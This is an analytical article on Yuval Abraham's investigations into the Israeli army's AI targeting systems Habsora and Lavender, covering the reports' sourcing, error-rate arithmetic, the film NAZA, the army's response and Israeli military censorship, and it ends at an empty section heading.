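# Yuval Abraham's reporting on the Israeli army's AI targeting systems, Habsora and Lavender

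## What the two investigations reported

In November 2023 and April 2024, the Israeli journalist and filmmaker Yuval Abraham published two investigations into software that the Israeli army used to choose bombing targets in the Gaza Strip. The first covered Habsora (Hebrew for "the Gospel"), which generates targets, mainly buildings, at high speed. The second covered Lavender, which rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Both investigations appeared in English in +972 Magazine and in Hebrew on its sister site, Local Call, and both rely mainly on unnamed intelligence officers.

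The war they describe began on 7 October 2023, when fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel. The fighters killed around 1,200 people and abducted about 240. Israel responded with a bombing campaign and later a ground invasion. According to Gaza's Health Ministry, Israeli forces killed about 15,000 Palestinians in the first six weeks.

### Abraham and the two outlets

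Abraham has written for both sites since 2019. Until the war he mostly covered the West Bank and East Jerusalem, and he co-directed *No Other Land*, a documentary about Israel's demolition of Palestinian homes in the Masafer Yatta area, which won an Oscar in 2025. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a podcast interview from about two years into the war, he said he changed subject because Palestinian journalists were already documenting the destruction in Gaza, while hardly anyone was reporting critically from inside the Israeli military. He also wanted to answer the argument that any crimes were the lapses of individual soldiers. He reasoned that if officers described protocols, the people who had set them would also be responsible.

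One soldier can establish that a strike happened, but establishing that it followed a rule requires someone who saw the rule or several people who describe it independently.

The outlets are small and make no claim to neutrality. +972 Magazine's *Our story* describes its publisher as a non-profit that was founded by Israeli and Palestinian journalists and has co-published Local Call with the organisation Just Vision since 2014. The magazine's newsletter page, *Get +972 directly in your inbox*, describes journalism that spotlights people working "to oppose occupation and apartheid". Abraham calls the war a genocide. NGO Monitor, a hostile watchdog group, accuses the magazine of promoting a marginal agenda in *Nine-Seven-Two (+972) Magazine*, and puts its 2024 income at 4.4 million shekels, a little over a million dollars.

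### Habsora: the report of 30 November 2023

The first investigation, +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'*, draws on Abraham's interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, including people from military intelligence and the air force. Several of them knew the targeting work from earlier wars. Abraham also used Palestinian testimony, casualty data and the army's statements.

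They divided the army's targets in Gaza into four kinds:

- tactical targets, such as rocket launchers, weapons stores and armed cells;
- underground targets, mainly tunnels, some of them beneath homes;
- "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings such as banks, universities and government offices;
- the family homes of suspected operatives of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

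Abraham's argument concerned the last two. The army's spokesperson said on 11 October that 1,329 of the 2,687 targets bombed in the first five days were power targets, nearly half. Three sources who had planned or carried out strikes on power targets in earlier operations said the purpose was to put "civil pressure" on Hamas. They were describing those earlier operations, in which they said the army emptied such buildings before bombing them. Abraham relied on residents' accounts and videos from Gaza for the claim that the army had stopped doing so consistently.

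The report presents Habsora as an explanation for the pace. The army had already described the system publicly on 2 November, when its spokesperson said that it used automatic tools to produce targets quickly and quoted a senior intelligence official who promised great damage to the enemy and minimal harm to non-combatants. According to Abraham's sources, the software processes more data than tens of thousands of officers could and recommends sites to bomb, including private homes where suspected operatives live, and an officer then looks over the target.

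Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, gave the best-known figures on speed in an interview with the Israeli news site Ynet before the war. He said that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the May 2021 operation the new machine produced 100 in a day. Abraham also compared the number of targets the army struck in each of its large operations. Dividing each number by the length of the operation gives the daily rate.

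| Operation | Targets struck | Days | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, up to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Officers who had served in 2014 and 2021 said that the air force struck 100 to 200 targets a day and ran out of targets of military value within weeks. Abraham suggested that Habsora may explain why this had not happened this time. The inference is reasonable, but neither he nor the army said how many of the 15,000 targets came from the system. The sources also said that the army had broadened its definition of a target to include the homes of junior Hamas members, which would also have lengthened the list. In mid-December, when the total had passed 22,000, the army was still presenting the software as a success. OPB's *Israel is using an AI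 system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the army's claim that the Gospel helped it identify combatants and equipment rapidly while reducing civilian casualties.

The headline's phrase comes from a former intelligence officer, who said that Habsora let the army run a "mass assassination factory" in which quantity mattered more than quality. The word "assassination" is his alone, but a second source also said the work was "like a factory". That source had worked in the Targets Administrative Division, which the army set up in 2019 to speed up target production with AI, and said commanders judged staff by how many targets they produced.

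Five sources confirmed that the file on each private home lists the number of civilians the army expects a strike to kill. Soldiers know this collateral damage figure by its Hebrew acronym, NAZA. Commanders set a limit on it. One source explained that under an order of "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike any target whose file predicted five or fewer civilian deaths. The evidence was weaker on how far the limit had risen since 7 October. One source said that the number of civilian deaths permitted in a strike on a senior Hamas commander had gone from dozens to hundreds. Another, who had worked on earlier operations, said that "to my understanding" the army could now mark the home of any Hamas fighter, whatever his rank.

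### Lavender: the report of 3 April 2024

The second investigation, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), relied on sources closer to the events. All six were intelligence officers who had served in the current war and were directly involved in using AI to generate targets for assassination. Abraham identified some of them by a letter, and most of the specific claims come from two: B., a senior officer who used Lavender, and A., who served in a target operations room. Fortune (2024) noted the day after it was published that +972 had also shared the accounts with the Guardian.

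The officers said that in earlier wars the army bombed a person at home, with his family around him, only if he was a senior commander, and an officer had to assemble the evidence on each man by hand. After 7 October, they said, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target who could be bombed at home. This covered tens of thousands of people, and B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives and did not know who they were.

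The army's data scientists trained Lavender on information about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The software identifies characteristics those people share, searches for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gives almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Officers choose a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

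Two sources from before the war support Abraham's account of how a system like Lavender works. The first is a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. Abraham obtained footage and slides of the lecture, in which the speaker described a machine that rates people by their likeness to known militants and said that the army first used it in 2021. The second is a book that the commander of Unit 8200 published under a pen name. It does not mention Lavender by name, but it is the source of the often-repeated examples of suspicious traits, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant or changing phones every few months. Both the speaker and the commander insisted that humans make the final decision.

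The only evidence of what happened after 7 October is testimony. Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people, most of them junior; the army denied that any such kill list existed. B. said that 37,000 was the figure at the system's peak and that the total changed with the threshold. He said that officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and that the system then sometimes marked police officers and civil defence workers.

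Several sources said that before approving a strike on a junior target, they only had to check that the person was male, since the armed wings have no women. The widely cited figure of 20 seconds per target comes from B.'s description of his own routine. He listened to a voice, did dozens of these checks a day, and thought he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Several officers reported the rule, which is decent evidence that it existed, but the duration is one man's estimate, and another officer may have taken longer. B. is a credible witness partly because he was not complaining. He trusted the statistics more than he trusted a soldier who had just lost a friend, and a second officer also defended accepting the machine's errors when the target was junior.

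After Lavender supplied names, the army used several programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, to track thousands of people at once and alert an officer when one of them entered his home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. Hours could pass between the alert and the bombing. A source described a case in which the army located a man at home at 8 p.m. and bombed the building at 3 a.m. By then he had moved elsewhere with his family, but two other families with children were in the building. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a family home when the intended target was not there.

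Several officers described a fixed collateral damage limit for junior targets, far above anything the army had previously accepted for low-ranking men, but they disagreed about the number. One put it at 20 civilians during the first weeks and another at 15. B. said that it was 15 in the first week, fell to five, then rose again, and that nobody really counted in those first days. The sources put the limit for senior commanders at more than 100. B. recalled that number from the strike of 2 December aimed at Wisam Farhat, a battalion commander, and one source said that the army had authorised about 300 deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, on 17 October.

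All these numbers are limits on how many civilians a strike could be expected to kill. The sources said the software estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number registered there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly fled. If half the area had left, a house of ten counted as five, even if displaced relatives had since moved in. A strike approved within the limit could therefore kill more civilians than the limit allowed, though it could also kill far fewer. In the podcast, Abraham invited listeners to multiply 40,000 suspected militants' houses by 20 civilians each. The result, 800,000, is over a third of Gaza's population. It shows how little the rule restrained the army, but it is not an estimate of how many people died.

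The accounts also differ on how long these practices lasted. The sources said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. But another officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save munitions. A. remembered the permissive limits lasting for most of his service, and another source said the whole Lavender list went into the tracking systems only some weeks into the war, when ground troops entered Gaza. The sources may have served in different places at different times. Abraham printed their accounts without reconciling them, and the length of the period directly affects how many people the policy killed.

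### What the 10% error rate can support

Abraham's figure for Lavender's errors comes from the army's own check, as his sources described it. Before the approval, intelligence personnel manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected, and found that it had correctly identified their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army judged that good enough. No document on the test has become public, so the exact sample size, the date and the definition of a correct answer remain unknown.

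If the rate held for the whole list, one marked person in ten was a mistake, and 10% of 37,000 is 3,700 people.

Sampling error alone makes that number quite uncertain. For a random sample of *n* people and an observed error rate *p*, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If *p* is 0.10 and *n* is 300, the margin is 3.4 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6.6% to 13.4%. On a list of 37,000, that is about 2,400 to 5,000 people. A sample of 900 would narrow the range to roughly 3,000 to 4,400.

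That arithmetic assumes the sample came from the same list, and it may not have. B. said that 37,000 was the peak and that officers reached larger totals by lowering the threshold. The people added by a lower threshold resemble known militants less, so a larger share of them should be mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that the analysts tested a list of 20,000 names with 10% errors, and that a lower threshold then added 17,000 names with 30% errors. The full list would contain 7,100 mistakes, almost twice the simple estimate.

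It is also unclear what the analysts counted as correct. Abraham describes the result in one place as accuracy about "affiliation with Hamas", and in another as meaning that 10% of the targets did not belong to its military wing. Hamas ran Gaza's government, so a civil defence worker on its payroll could count as affiliated without belonging to the military wing. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included such workers under the label "Hamas operative". If the analysts used the same loose label, more than 10% of the targets were not fighters. Given what B. said about how little Israel knew about junior members, the analysts also had no roster of them to check against, and could only compare Lavender's output with their own reading of the intelligence.

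Even an exact count of people wrongly marked would not show how many were wrongly killed, because the army did not bomb everyone on the list and some strikes missed a man who had left the house. B. spoke of "thousands" of people killed, but no source said how many of the 37,000 were among them. The figure of 3,700 leaves out everyone who died beside a target, including the families of men whom Lavender had identified correctly. The officers' own account suggests that these bystanders were most of the dead. The figure may also leave out what B. called the most common mistake, in which a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger and the army bombed whoever was carrying it. In earlier wars, intelligence staff checked after an assassination whom the bomb had killed, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. The sources said the army dropped that check for junior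 targets to save time, so it probably never knew how many people it had wrongly killed.

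## How the officers were found, interviewed and checked

Almost everything known about how Abraham found and checked the officers comes from Abraham himself, in the podcast interview, an April 2025 talk in Perugia, Italy, and an article about his later film.

### Finding the officers

In the podcast, Abraham told +972 Magazine that few of his sources came to him. He usually starts with someone he can reach, asks whether they know anybody close to the subject, and moves from one contact to the next until he finds someone with direct knowledge, who may never have considered speaking to a journalist. Because military service is compulsory in Israel, a great many people have something to tell.

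He also cold-calls people. According to *+972 and Local Call*, the Global Investigative Journalism Network's account of the Perugia talk, he said that he is an Israeli with a good Israeli accent, that people do not find him threatening, and that they "just talk".

Abraham's conversations with sources can last four to six hours. He tells each source at the start that most of what they say will not appear and that he alone decides what the story is about. He looks for war crimes and the people accountable for them, and leaves out anything else, even if the source finds it interesting. He speaks to some people only to confirm a point he already has. He accepts that a few sources will be angry when they read the result and will never talk to him again.

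Abraham sorts his sources into two broad kinds, with many people in between. The first are whistleblowers, who feel guilty about what they saw or did. Some of them joined or rejoined the intelligence corps after 7 October, horrified by the Hamas attack, and soon concluded that they were taking part in atrocities. They wanted other Israelis to know. The second kind see nothing wrong with what they did. They are proud of their work and glad that a journalist is interested in it.

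Having both guilty and proud officers as sources helps, because they are likely to distort their accounts in different ways. A guilty officer may make the system sound worse than it was, and a proud one may make it sound more efficient, or himself more important. If both describe the same rule, a shared grudge is unlikely to be the reason. B., the senior officer who was the source for much of the Lavender report, sounds more like the proud kind. But the articles do not sort their sources this way, so readers can seldom tell whether officers of both kinds support a particular claim.

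### The three-source rule

How much confirmation Abraham wants depends on how serious the claim is and whether he has evidence besides testimony. If he has only testimony, he requires at least three sources. He often has four or five, and has had as many as twelve.

Single strikes are the hardest to confirm, because many officers work under a general rule but only a handful may know how many civilian deaths a commander authorised in one attack. Abraham gave the examples of the strikes on Ibrahim Biari and Ayman Nofal, two senior Hamas commanders. For each strike, he needed three people who could confirm the authorised number. He described his frustration at waiting for a third source when he was already sure that the story was true and believed that it might add to the pressure to end the war.

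Abraham said that a tangible record, such as an image, a video or the contents of a WhatsApp group, could be enough by itself once he had established that it was authentic. A record made at the time does not depend on anyone's memory, although a written order does not prove that people followed it. The only such material in the Lavender report is the Tel Aviv lecture, which took place before the war, so the report's wartime claims fall under the rule for testimony.

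The published articles look less uniform than the rule. These are the numbers of officers they cite for some of their main claims:

| Claim | Officers cited |
|---|---|
| The file on each private home lists the expected civilian deaths | 5 |
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | 4 |
| The army bombed a family home while the target was elsewhere | 3 |
| The army authorised about 300 deaths to kill Nofal | 1 |
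| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each target | 1 |

The Nofal figure is odd because Abraham named that strike as one that needed three sources. Two other people may have confirmed it without appearing in the text, as some of his sources do, or he may apply the rule only to the central claims and rely on individual officers for the details. The articles do not explain this, so it is safest to count the sources for each claim separately.

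### When three officers are three witnesses

Counting also assumes that the sources are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each officer has a one in ten chance of being wrong about some point. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. But suppose there is also a probability *c* that all three are repeating a single account, perhaps a rumour that went round the unit. With *p* as the chance that one account is wrong, the chance that all three are wrong becomes

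*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × *p*³

If *c* is 30%, the result is about 3%, some thirty times worse. Raising the number of sources from three to twelve barely lowers that risk while *c* stays at 30%, because almost all of it comes from the sources' shared origin. Adding a fourth officer from another unit reduces the risk more than adding nine from the same unit as the first three.

Three officers' accounts are nearly independent if the officers held different posts or served at different times, Abraham reached them through different people, and each describes something he did or saw himself. The Lavender sources meet this standard in part. They disagreed about whether the limit for a junior target was 15 or 20 civilians, which suggests that nobody had coached them, though it also shows that their memories were imprecise. A figure they all agree on, such as the 37,000, is easier to pick up second-hand,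 since four officers could all have heard it in one briefing.

Even then, officers who sat through the same briefing would be good witnesses to what the army told its staff, but their testimony would do little to show that it was true. The same applies to the 90% accuracy figure if the officers who cited it had not done the checking themselves.

In the podcast, Abraham talked about the number of sources but did not say how he rules out a common origin for their accounts. Referral chains increase this risk, because people tend to refer a journalist to friends and close colleagues, who are likely to have heard the same things.

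An officer's job also limits what he can know. An intelligence officer can say first-hand what the surveillance showed, what checks he made on a name, how many expected deaths the file listed and what limit his superiors gave him. Unless he was in the room, he can only infer, perhaps with good reason, what a military lawyer advised, why a commander approved or rejected the final strike, or what the chief of staff meant to achieve.

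The selection of sources matters most for claims about how common something was. If several officers received an order to accept 15 civilian deaths, the order existed, however Abraham came to meet them. The interviews are weaker evidence of how often officers refused a strike or lawyers lowered the number of civilian deaths allowed. People with such stories may be less likely to talk to him, and if they do, the stories may be left out when a five-hour conversation is cut down to an article about war crimes. Abraham said he stays true to what a source says but adds context, including Palestinian voices, when a quotation is too close to the army spokesperson's version. That is reasonable, but he did not mention doing the same for quotations that lean the other way.

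### Two objections to anonymity

Readers on opposite sides have criticised the use of unnamed officers, and some dismiss the articles because they cannot check the claims. Abraham conceded that this is a drawback. He said he always tries to get people on the record and sometimes succeeds. He also said that larger news organisations, including the New York Times and the Washington Post, later confirmed much of his reporting.

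Later confirmation is the stronger part of that answer because it does not depend on trusting Abraham, but it supports only the claims that other reporters confirmed without relying on the same officers. Articles could also reduce part of the difficulty without naming anyone by stating, for each claim, what sort of post the officer held, in which months, and whether he saw what he described or heard about it, though each added detail would make him easier to find. The Lavender report does some of this when it gives a source a letter and a role, but it attributes many quotations to "a source" with no further description.

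Other readers object that Abraham is protecting people who have admitted to war crimes. He replied that he is a journalist, not a prosecutor, and that his choice is between a story with anonymous sources and no story. He accepted that some of the people he interviews are personally guilty. But their accounts also implicate the commanders and politicians above them, whose names are publicly known, so he thinks publishing does more for accountability than staying silent.

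This argument for publishing is hard to fault. Anonymous testimony is less useful for holding people accountable, because a court cannot cross-examine B. Investigators can use his account to work out which orders and files to demand, but a conviction would still require the files or a witness willing to appear. Naming the officers would meet both objections, but officers would then probably refuse to talk to Abraham.

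### The film NAZA

Abraham kept interviewing soldiers after the two reports. He and Rachel Szor, who had co-directed *No Other Land* with him, turned the interviews into a documentary, *NAZA*. It premiered at the Venice Film Festival in September 2026 and won the Special Jury Prize. The Guardian and James Wilson produced it.

In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), the two directors said they made it by interviewing 24 soldiers over three years, at night on the rooftops of Tel Aviv. Most were intelligence officers. All of them feared retaliation by the state and agreed to speak only if the directors concealed their identities. Some took months to decide. The directors named guilt, shame and professional pride among the soldiers' motives, a range similar to the one Abraham had described before.

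The film is a later stage of the same work, so it cannot separately confirm the articles. The directors said they had found some of the testimony so urgent that they published it almost immediately in their investigative reports. They did not say how many of the film's 24 sources had appeared in the Habsora and Lavender reports, which cite seven and six officers respectively. Abraham's sources for the three works therefore number between 24, if all of those officers are in the film, and 37, if none are.

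The directors left out most of what the soldiers felt about their actions, because they did not want to draw attention away from the victims. This makes the evidence harder to judge, because motive is one of the few things left by which to assess a witness whose name and face are hidden.

One officer's testimony combines observation with interpretation. He described hundreds of cases in which he knew that a family was going about its life, with a television on or a baby crying, and then gave the clearance to bomb. He could know this first-hand. Asked why he did it, he answered that "the objective is to destroy". His answer is evidence of how he understood his orders, which matters because he acted on that understanding, but his word alone can't establish what the people who wrote the orders intended. The directors went further and concluded from the testimony as a whole that the mass killing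 of civilians was premeditated.

### The army's objections to the witnesses

On 11 September the Israeli army (IDF) rejected the film's allegations. It objected that nobody can verify who the interviewees are, whether they served in the army, or in what role. It also argued that junior soldiers could not know the national and military strategy they were discussing, that some described situations that would not have involved intelligence soldiers, and that they misused legal terms such as genocide.

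The first objection is correct as far as the public is concerned, but it is not evidence that the witnesses are false. It is also hard to reconcile with the second, because the army was calling people junior when it could not identify them. The army had not seen the whole film either. Yehoshua (2026) writes in *IDF seeks Shin Bet help probing NAZA film, possible classified leaks* that the army learned the film's main contents from a report by the cultural representative of Israel's embassy in Rome, who had watched it.

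By October the army had made its argument more precise. Shapiro (2026), in *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*, quoted a rebuttal in which the army said that the interviewees usually described only the first stages of an attack, which involve intelligence. Operational bodies then plan and carry out the strike, lawyers review it, and commanders approve or reject it. The film includes few of these people. The army accused the interviewees of speculating about the later stages.

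This is a fair criticism of any claim about the legal review or the final decision. It applies less to the core of the Lavender report, which concerns the intelligence stages: how the software marked people, how long officers checked a name and what limits they worked under. The officers also spoke of approving strikes themselves. Both accounts can be true if an intelligence officer cleared the target and a commander then cleared the attack. If so, the open question is how often the commander refused. Abraham's sources could answer that only in part, and the army has published no figures.

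The army also complained that the directors had not put their allegations to it before the release. If so, they skipped a useful check, because a response can expose a mistake in time to correct it.

The September statement added that army orders require any soldier, including the interviewees, to report violations of the law they see. That procedure suits a soldier who has seen a comrade break the rules, but Abraham's sources mostly describe people following the rules.

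### The search for the interviewees

Three days after that statement, Chief of Staff Eyal Zamir ordered a legal review and an investigation into leaks. Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *‘Blood libel’* that Zamir told the Military Advocate General, the army's chief lawyer, to examine possible legal steps against the film and those involved in it. These steps could extend to interviewees who had disclosed classified intelligence, and the army would separately consider what to do about any who were still serving. Unit 8200 caused particular concern because it works with foreign intelligence services and many of its veterans do business abroad.

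The army then asked the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, for help. Yehoshua reported on 15 September that the agency had not joined the investigation and was waiting for a formal request, which depended on a decision by the Military Advocate General and the attorney general.

Reports differ on whether the army had opened its own investigation. Israel National News' *IDF turns to Shin Bet in 'Naza' investigation* (2026) said the Information Security Department had already begun one, and that others were under way in several units suspected of supplying material. A day later, *טוויסט בעלילה* (הרץ and ניסני, 2026), on the Hebrew news site Kikar HaShabbat, cited the same department as saying that no criminal investigation was open, because the army had not seen the film and did not know who took part. Both can be true if the army had started an internal inquiry without opening a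 criminal case.

הרץ and ניסני also reported that Zamir had ordered the Intelligence Directorate, the military prosecution and the air force to identify the interviewees at once. But the Military Advocate General, Itai Ofir, told a meeting there was no legal basis for prosecution unless someone had disclosed secrets or committed a field security offence. Disciplinary action remained possible if soldiers had broken orders. Some senior officers thought Zamir was wrong to attack the film so sharply before watching it.

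The army's search for the sources weakens any suggestion that they are obvious inventions, because the army thought it likely enough that real soldiers had talked to involve three of its branches and approach the Shin Bet. But the search doesn't prove that the sources are genuine. The army would have to investigate a possible leak from Unit 8200 even if it doubted most of the testimony, and the order to identify the sources shows that it had not yet identified them when it gave the order. A prosecution for disclosing secrets, or an army statement that a particular interviewee had held the post he described, would be much stronger evidence. Either would establish that a source had real access, though he could still be mistaken about what he saw.

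Culture minister Miki Zohar asked the Shin Bet to investigate the directors for treason and said they might end up in prison, according to i24NEWS's *Miki Zohar asks Shin Bet to investigate Yuval Abraham, Rachel Szor* (2026). Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced a bill to strip citizenship from Israelis who "defame" soldiers abroad, and named the film, according to *Netanyahu escalates threats against ‘NAZA’ filmmakers with proposed citizenship law* (2026) by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ). On 18 September, CPJ and ten other press freedom groups asked Israel to protect the two directors, describing growing intimidation of them, their families and the outlets that publish their work (CPJ, 2026).

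Demonstrators gathered outside the home of one director's parents. The Jerusalem Post's *Protesters demonstrate outside home of parents' of ‘NAZA’ director* reported the protest under the words "Death sentence for traitors". *Yuval Abraham, director de 'NAZA'* (Ramón, 2026), an article for the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, reported that both directors had left Israel by 9 October after receiving threats. Their treatment makes the interviewees' fear of exposure more credible, and makes it less likely that any interviewee will now speak under their own name.

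In the latest reported step in the inquiry, Netanyahu sent a letter on 11 October asking the head of the Shin Bet, the attorney general and Zamir to investigate the film's participants. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu demands investigation into 'NAZA' documentary participants*, he wanted them prosecuted for serious information security offences, criminal defamation and damage to Israel's interests. The first two charges are hard to reconcile, because a soldier who reveals a secret is telling at least part of the truth, while a defamation case would normally require that he lied. Different statements in the film could conceivably support each charge. No indictment or interviewee's name appears to have become public since.

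## The military censor and the Guardian's access to the testimonies

Abraham can't freely publish what officers tell him, because +972 Magazine and Local Call operate from Israel and must submit articles on security matters to the military censor, which can cut or ban them. The Guardian, which published its own articles on Habsora and Lavender, has more freedom because it is a foreign newspaper.

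### What the censor can do

The censor's powers come from emergency regulations from the 1940s that are still in force. According to +972 Magazine's *Israeli military censor bans highest number of articles in over a decade*, they apply to every journalist who works in Israel or for an Israeli publication, and they cover any article on "security issues". The censor's definition of that term runs to six pages and includes the army, the intelligence agencies, arms deals and parts of Israel's foreign relations. Editors decide which articles to submit, but the censor can cut an article that an outlet published without submitting it.

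In 1989 Israel's High Court ruled that the censor may intervene only if there is a "near certainty" that publication would do real damage to state security. CPJ's *Under the radar Israel steps up censorship and suppression of independent reporting* (2025) confirms that the military cannot censor an article merely because it could hurt the country's reputation, but cites Haggai Mattar, +972's executive director, who thinks the censor does so anyway. The chief censor, Kobi Mandelblit, has said that Netanyahu pushed him to censor more widely, even in cases with no security justification.

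An outlet that ignores the censor risks a fine, suspension, closure or criminal charges. The threat alone seems to be enough. In 2023 the censor found 3,415 news items that outlets should have submitted but didn't, and 414 that broke its orders. Yet +972 knew of no prosecutions in recent years, and still knew of none when it published *Breaking new records, Israel sees unprecedented spike in media censorship* (+972 Magazine, 2025).

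Outlets are not allowed to reveal that the censor has changed an article, so readers see no gap or note where text was removed. Occasionally a cut makes an article read oddly. Columbia Journalism Review cites an August 2025 article on the Israeli site Walla, which reported that the prime minister's office at the military headquarters in Tel Aviv was unusable and needed renovation. The article gave no reason for the damage, though Israel was in conflict with Iran at the time.

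### How much the censor cuts

Each year +972 and the Movement for Freedom of Information in Israel ask the censor for its totals. Brison (2026), in *15 articles a day*, reported the 2025 results in +972 and found that censorship peaked during that year's war with Iran. News Times' *Israel’s censor silenced 5,700 reports in 2025* (2026) gives the exact counts from the same data. The table's last column shows the daily average of bans and partial cuts combined.

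| Year | Items submitted | Banned | Partly cut | Interventions per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10,527 | 613 | 2,703 | 9.1 |
| 2024 | 20,770 | 1,635 | 6,265 | 21.6 |
| 2025 | – | 753 | 4,974 | 15.7 |

The Lavender report appeared in 2024, the year of heaviest military censorship since +972 began collecting the data in 2011. The censor intervened in 38% of the items submitted that year, up from 31.5% in 2023. The rate also depends partly on how cautious editors are, because submitting harmless articles lowers it.

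The censor refused to break the totals down by outlet or by reason, so outsiders cannot tell how much Local Call lost or whether articles about targeting were censored more heavily than others. The totals also leave out stories that journalists never start. Meron Rapoport, an editor at Local Call, told the Perugia panel that there are many subjects his newsroom does not investigate because it knows the censor would block the result, GIJN reported.

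### A review by telephone

Rapoport usually deals with the censor for Abraham's investigations, though Abraham has done it a few times. On +972 Magazine's podcast, Abraham described the review as a telephone call with a military officer, who goes through the article paragraph by paragraph and says which lines or words to delete. The censor sends nothing in writing, so unless the editors keep notes, there is no list of cuts to compare with the published text.

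Abraham described two ways to save material from the censor. One is to find an earlier publication of the same fact, such as a passing mention in an obscure Hebrew magazine, because the censor then has little ground for banning it. The university lecture and the published book behind the Lavender report would both have helped in this way, although Abraham has not said he used them for that purpose.

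The other is to collect more testimonies than the article needs. If he has interviewed six to eight people and the censor removes up to three of them, he still has enough to publish. This may explain why some claims in print, such as the Nofal figure, cite fewer officers than his three-source rule requires. The censor may have removed the other accounts, and +972 could not legally say so. But readers cannot distinguish such a claim from one that only ever had one officer behind it, so they have no reason to give it more weight than one account deserves.

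After the call, the editors decide whether the remaining text is still worth publishing. Abraham said that cuts sometimes remove so much that a story no longer reflects reality, and that they can then drop it. He also told listeners that the reality is worse than whatever they read, which he called an intuition based on years of reporting. He may well be right, but readers cannot check this. Some of what the censor removes may be operational detail that makes nobody look worse. Losing it would still matter, because a unit's name, a date or a technical description often lets an outsider test a source's account.

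### The story about gas in the tunnels

The best example of the censor changing its position is a story about bunker-busting bombs, which explode deep underground. In January 2024 +972 and Local Call reported that the army was using the lethal gas these bombs release to kill militants in Gaza's tunnels. Rapoport said the outlets had a lot of trouble with the censor over the first version. After it emerged that the gas had also suffocated Israeli hostages, and other media began to discuss it, the censor allowed a much more detailed article.

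By then the public already knew more. Other outlets were discussing the gas, so the censor could hardly argue that a fuller article would cause new damage. Readers of the January version could not have known that it was incomplete.

Rapoport said that the use of gas as a weapon is very sensitive for a Jewish state. That sounds like a concern about reputation, which gives some support to Mattar's complaint. There may also have been a security reason, since details of how the bombs worked could have helped Hamas protect its tunnels. Neither Rapoport nor the censor has said which passages were removed, so the example is inconclusive. The Lavender report counts against Mattar's complaint, because the censor let it through and it did great harm to Israel's reputation abroad.

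### What clearance is worth

The censor's approval of the Lavender article does not confirm that the article is true. The officer who reviews an article decides only whether publishing it would harm security, so he could pass a false claim because it reveals nothing sensitive. He may know nothing about the unit in question, and the law gives him no power to correct a mistake that harms only the army's image.

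If the military censor removes a claim, that is arguably better evidence that the claim is true than if the censor approves it. A number the censor insists on removing may well be real, although the censor might also remove a false number because it could do damage. Readers never learn about the removal, so they cannot use it as evidence.

Clearance means the censor did not find a near certainty of real damage in the published text, which makes it harder for the army to argue later that the article endangered the state. Clearance does not protect the officers, who may have broken their secrecy obligations by speaking to Abraham.

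### The argument over compliance

Some readers criticise +972 for submitting to the censor. They object that a magazine that opposes the occupation is letting the army edit its reporting on the army, and that the law prevents it from showing readers where. Abraham replied that the outlets have two bad options. They can work within the system while pushing back against it, or bypass it and face closure, in which case they would publish nothing.

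This reply is weakened by the fact that, by +972's own account, hundreds of items broke the censor's orders in 2023 without any known prosecution. But +972 has little support in government and can't assume it would be treated as leniently as other outlets. In May 2024 the cabinet showed that it was willing to close a news organisation when it used a separate law to shut down the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera in Israel. Breaking the censor's orders could also lead to the arrest of the outlets' staff. Given those risks, complying seems reasonable, as long as readers know that an article may be incomplete. +972 tells them this in general terms on its podcast and in its annual reports on the censor.

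### What the Guardian had

The Guardian's Lavender article relied on accounts from officers who had spoken to Abraham, which +972 had shared with the newspaper. Abraham has since said that he worked on many of his stories with the Guardian's investigative reporters, including Harry Davies, Emma Graham-Harrison and Bethan McKernan.

Readers who saw the same figures in both publications were therefore reading the same witnesses twice. If B. misremembered something, both publications would repeat the error. A second outlet can still check the journalist's work. If the Guardian's reporters had listened to recordings or met the officers, that would be good evidence that the officers exist and that Abraham quoted them accurately, but not that the officers were right. To check that, the Guardian would have needed its own sources or documents, and any such material deserves separate weight. Meyer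 (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, wrote that Fortune could not verify the accounts.

The Guardian made some contributions of its own. After publication, the army sent it a lengthy statement on Lavender, which became a main source for the army's side of the dispute. The newspaper also brought the testimonies to a far larger audience than +972 could have reached.

The Guardian's interest in the work has grown since then. It produced the film NAZA, which is based on investigations Abraham published between 2023 and 2025 in Local Call, +972 and the Guardian, as Kaminer reported in *After Oscar win, 'No Other Land' creators head to Venice* (2026). The film's Hebrew website lists articles from Haaretz, the New York Times, the Washington Post and others as investigations by other media, but includes the Guardian with +972 and Local Call as a place to read Abraham's own work.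 It makes sense to treat the Guardian as a partner in the reporting, not as an outside check on it.

### Naming the commander of Unit 8200

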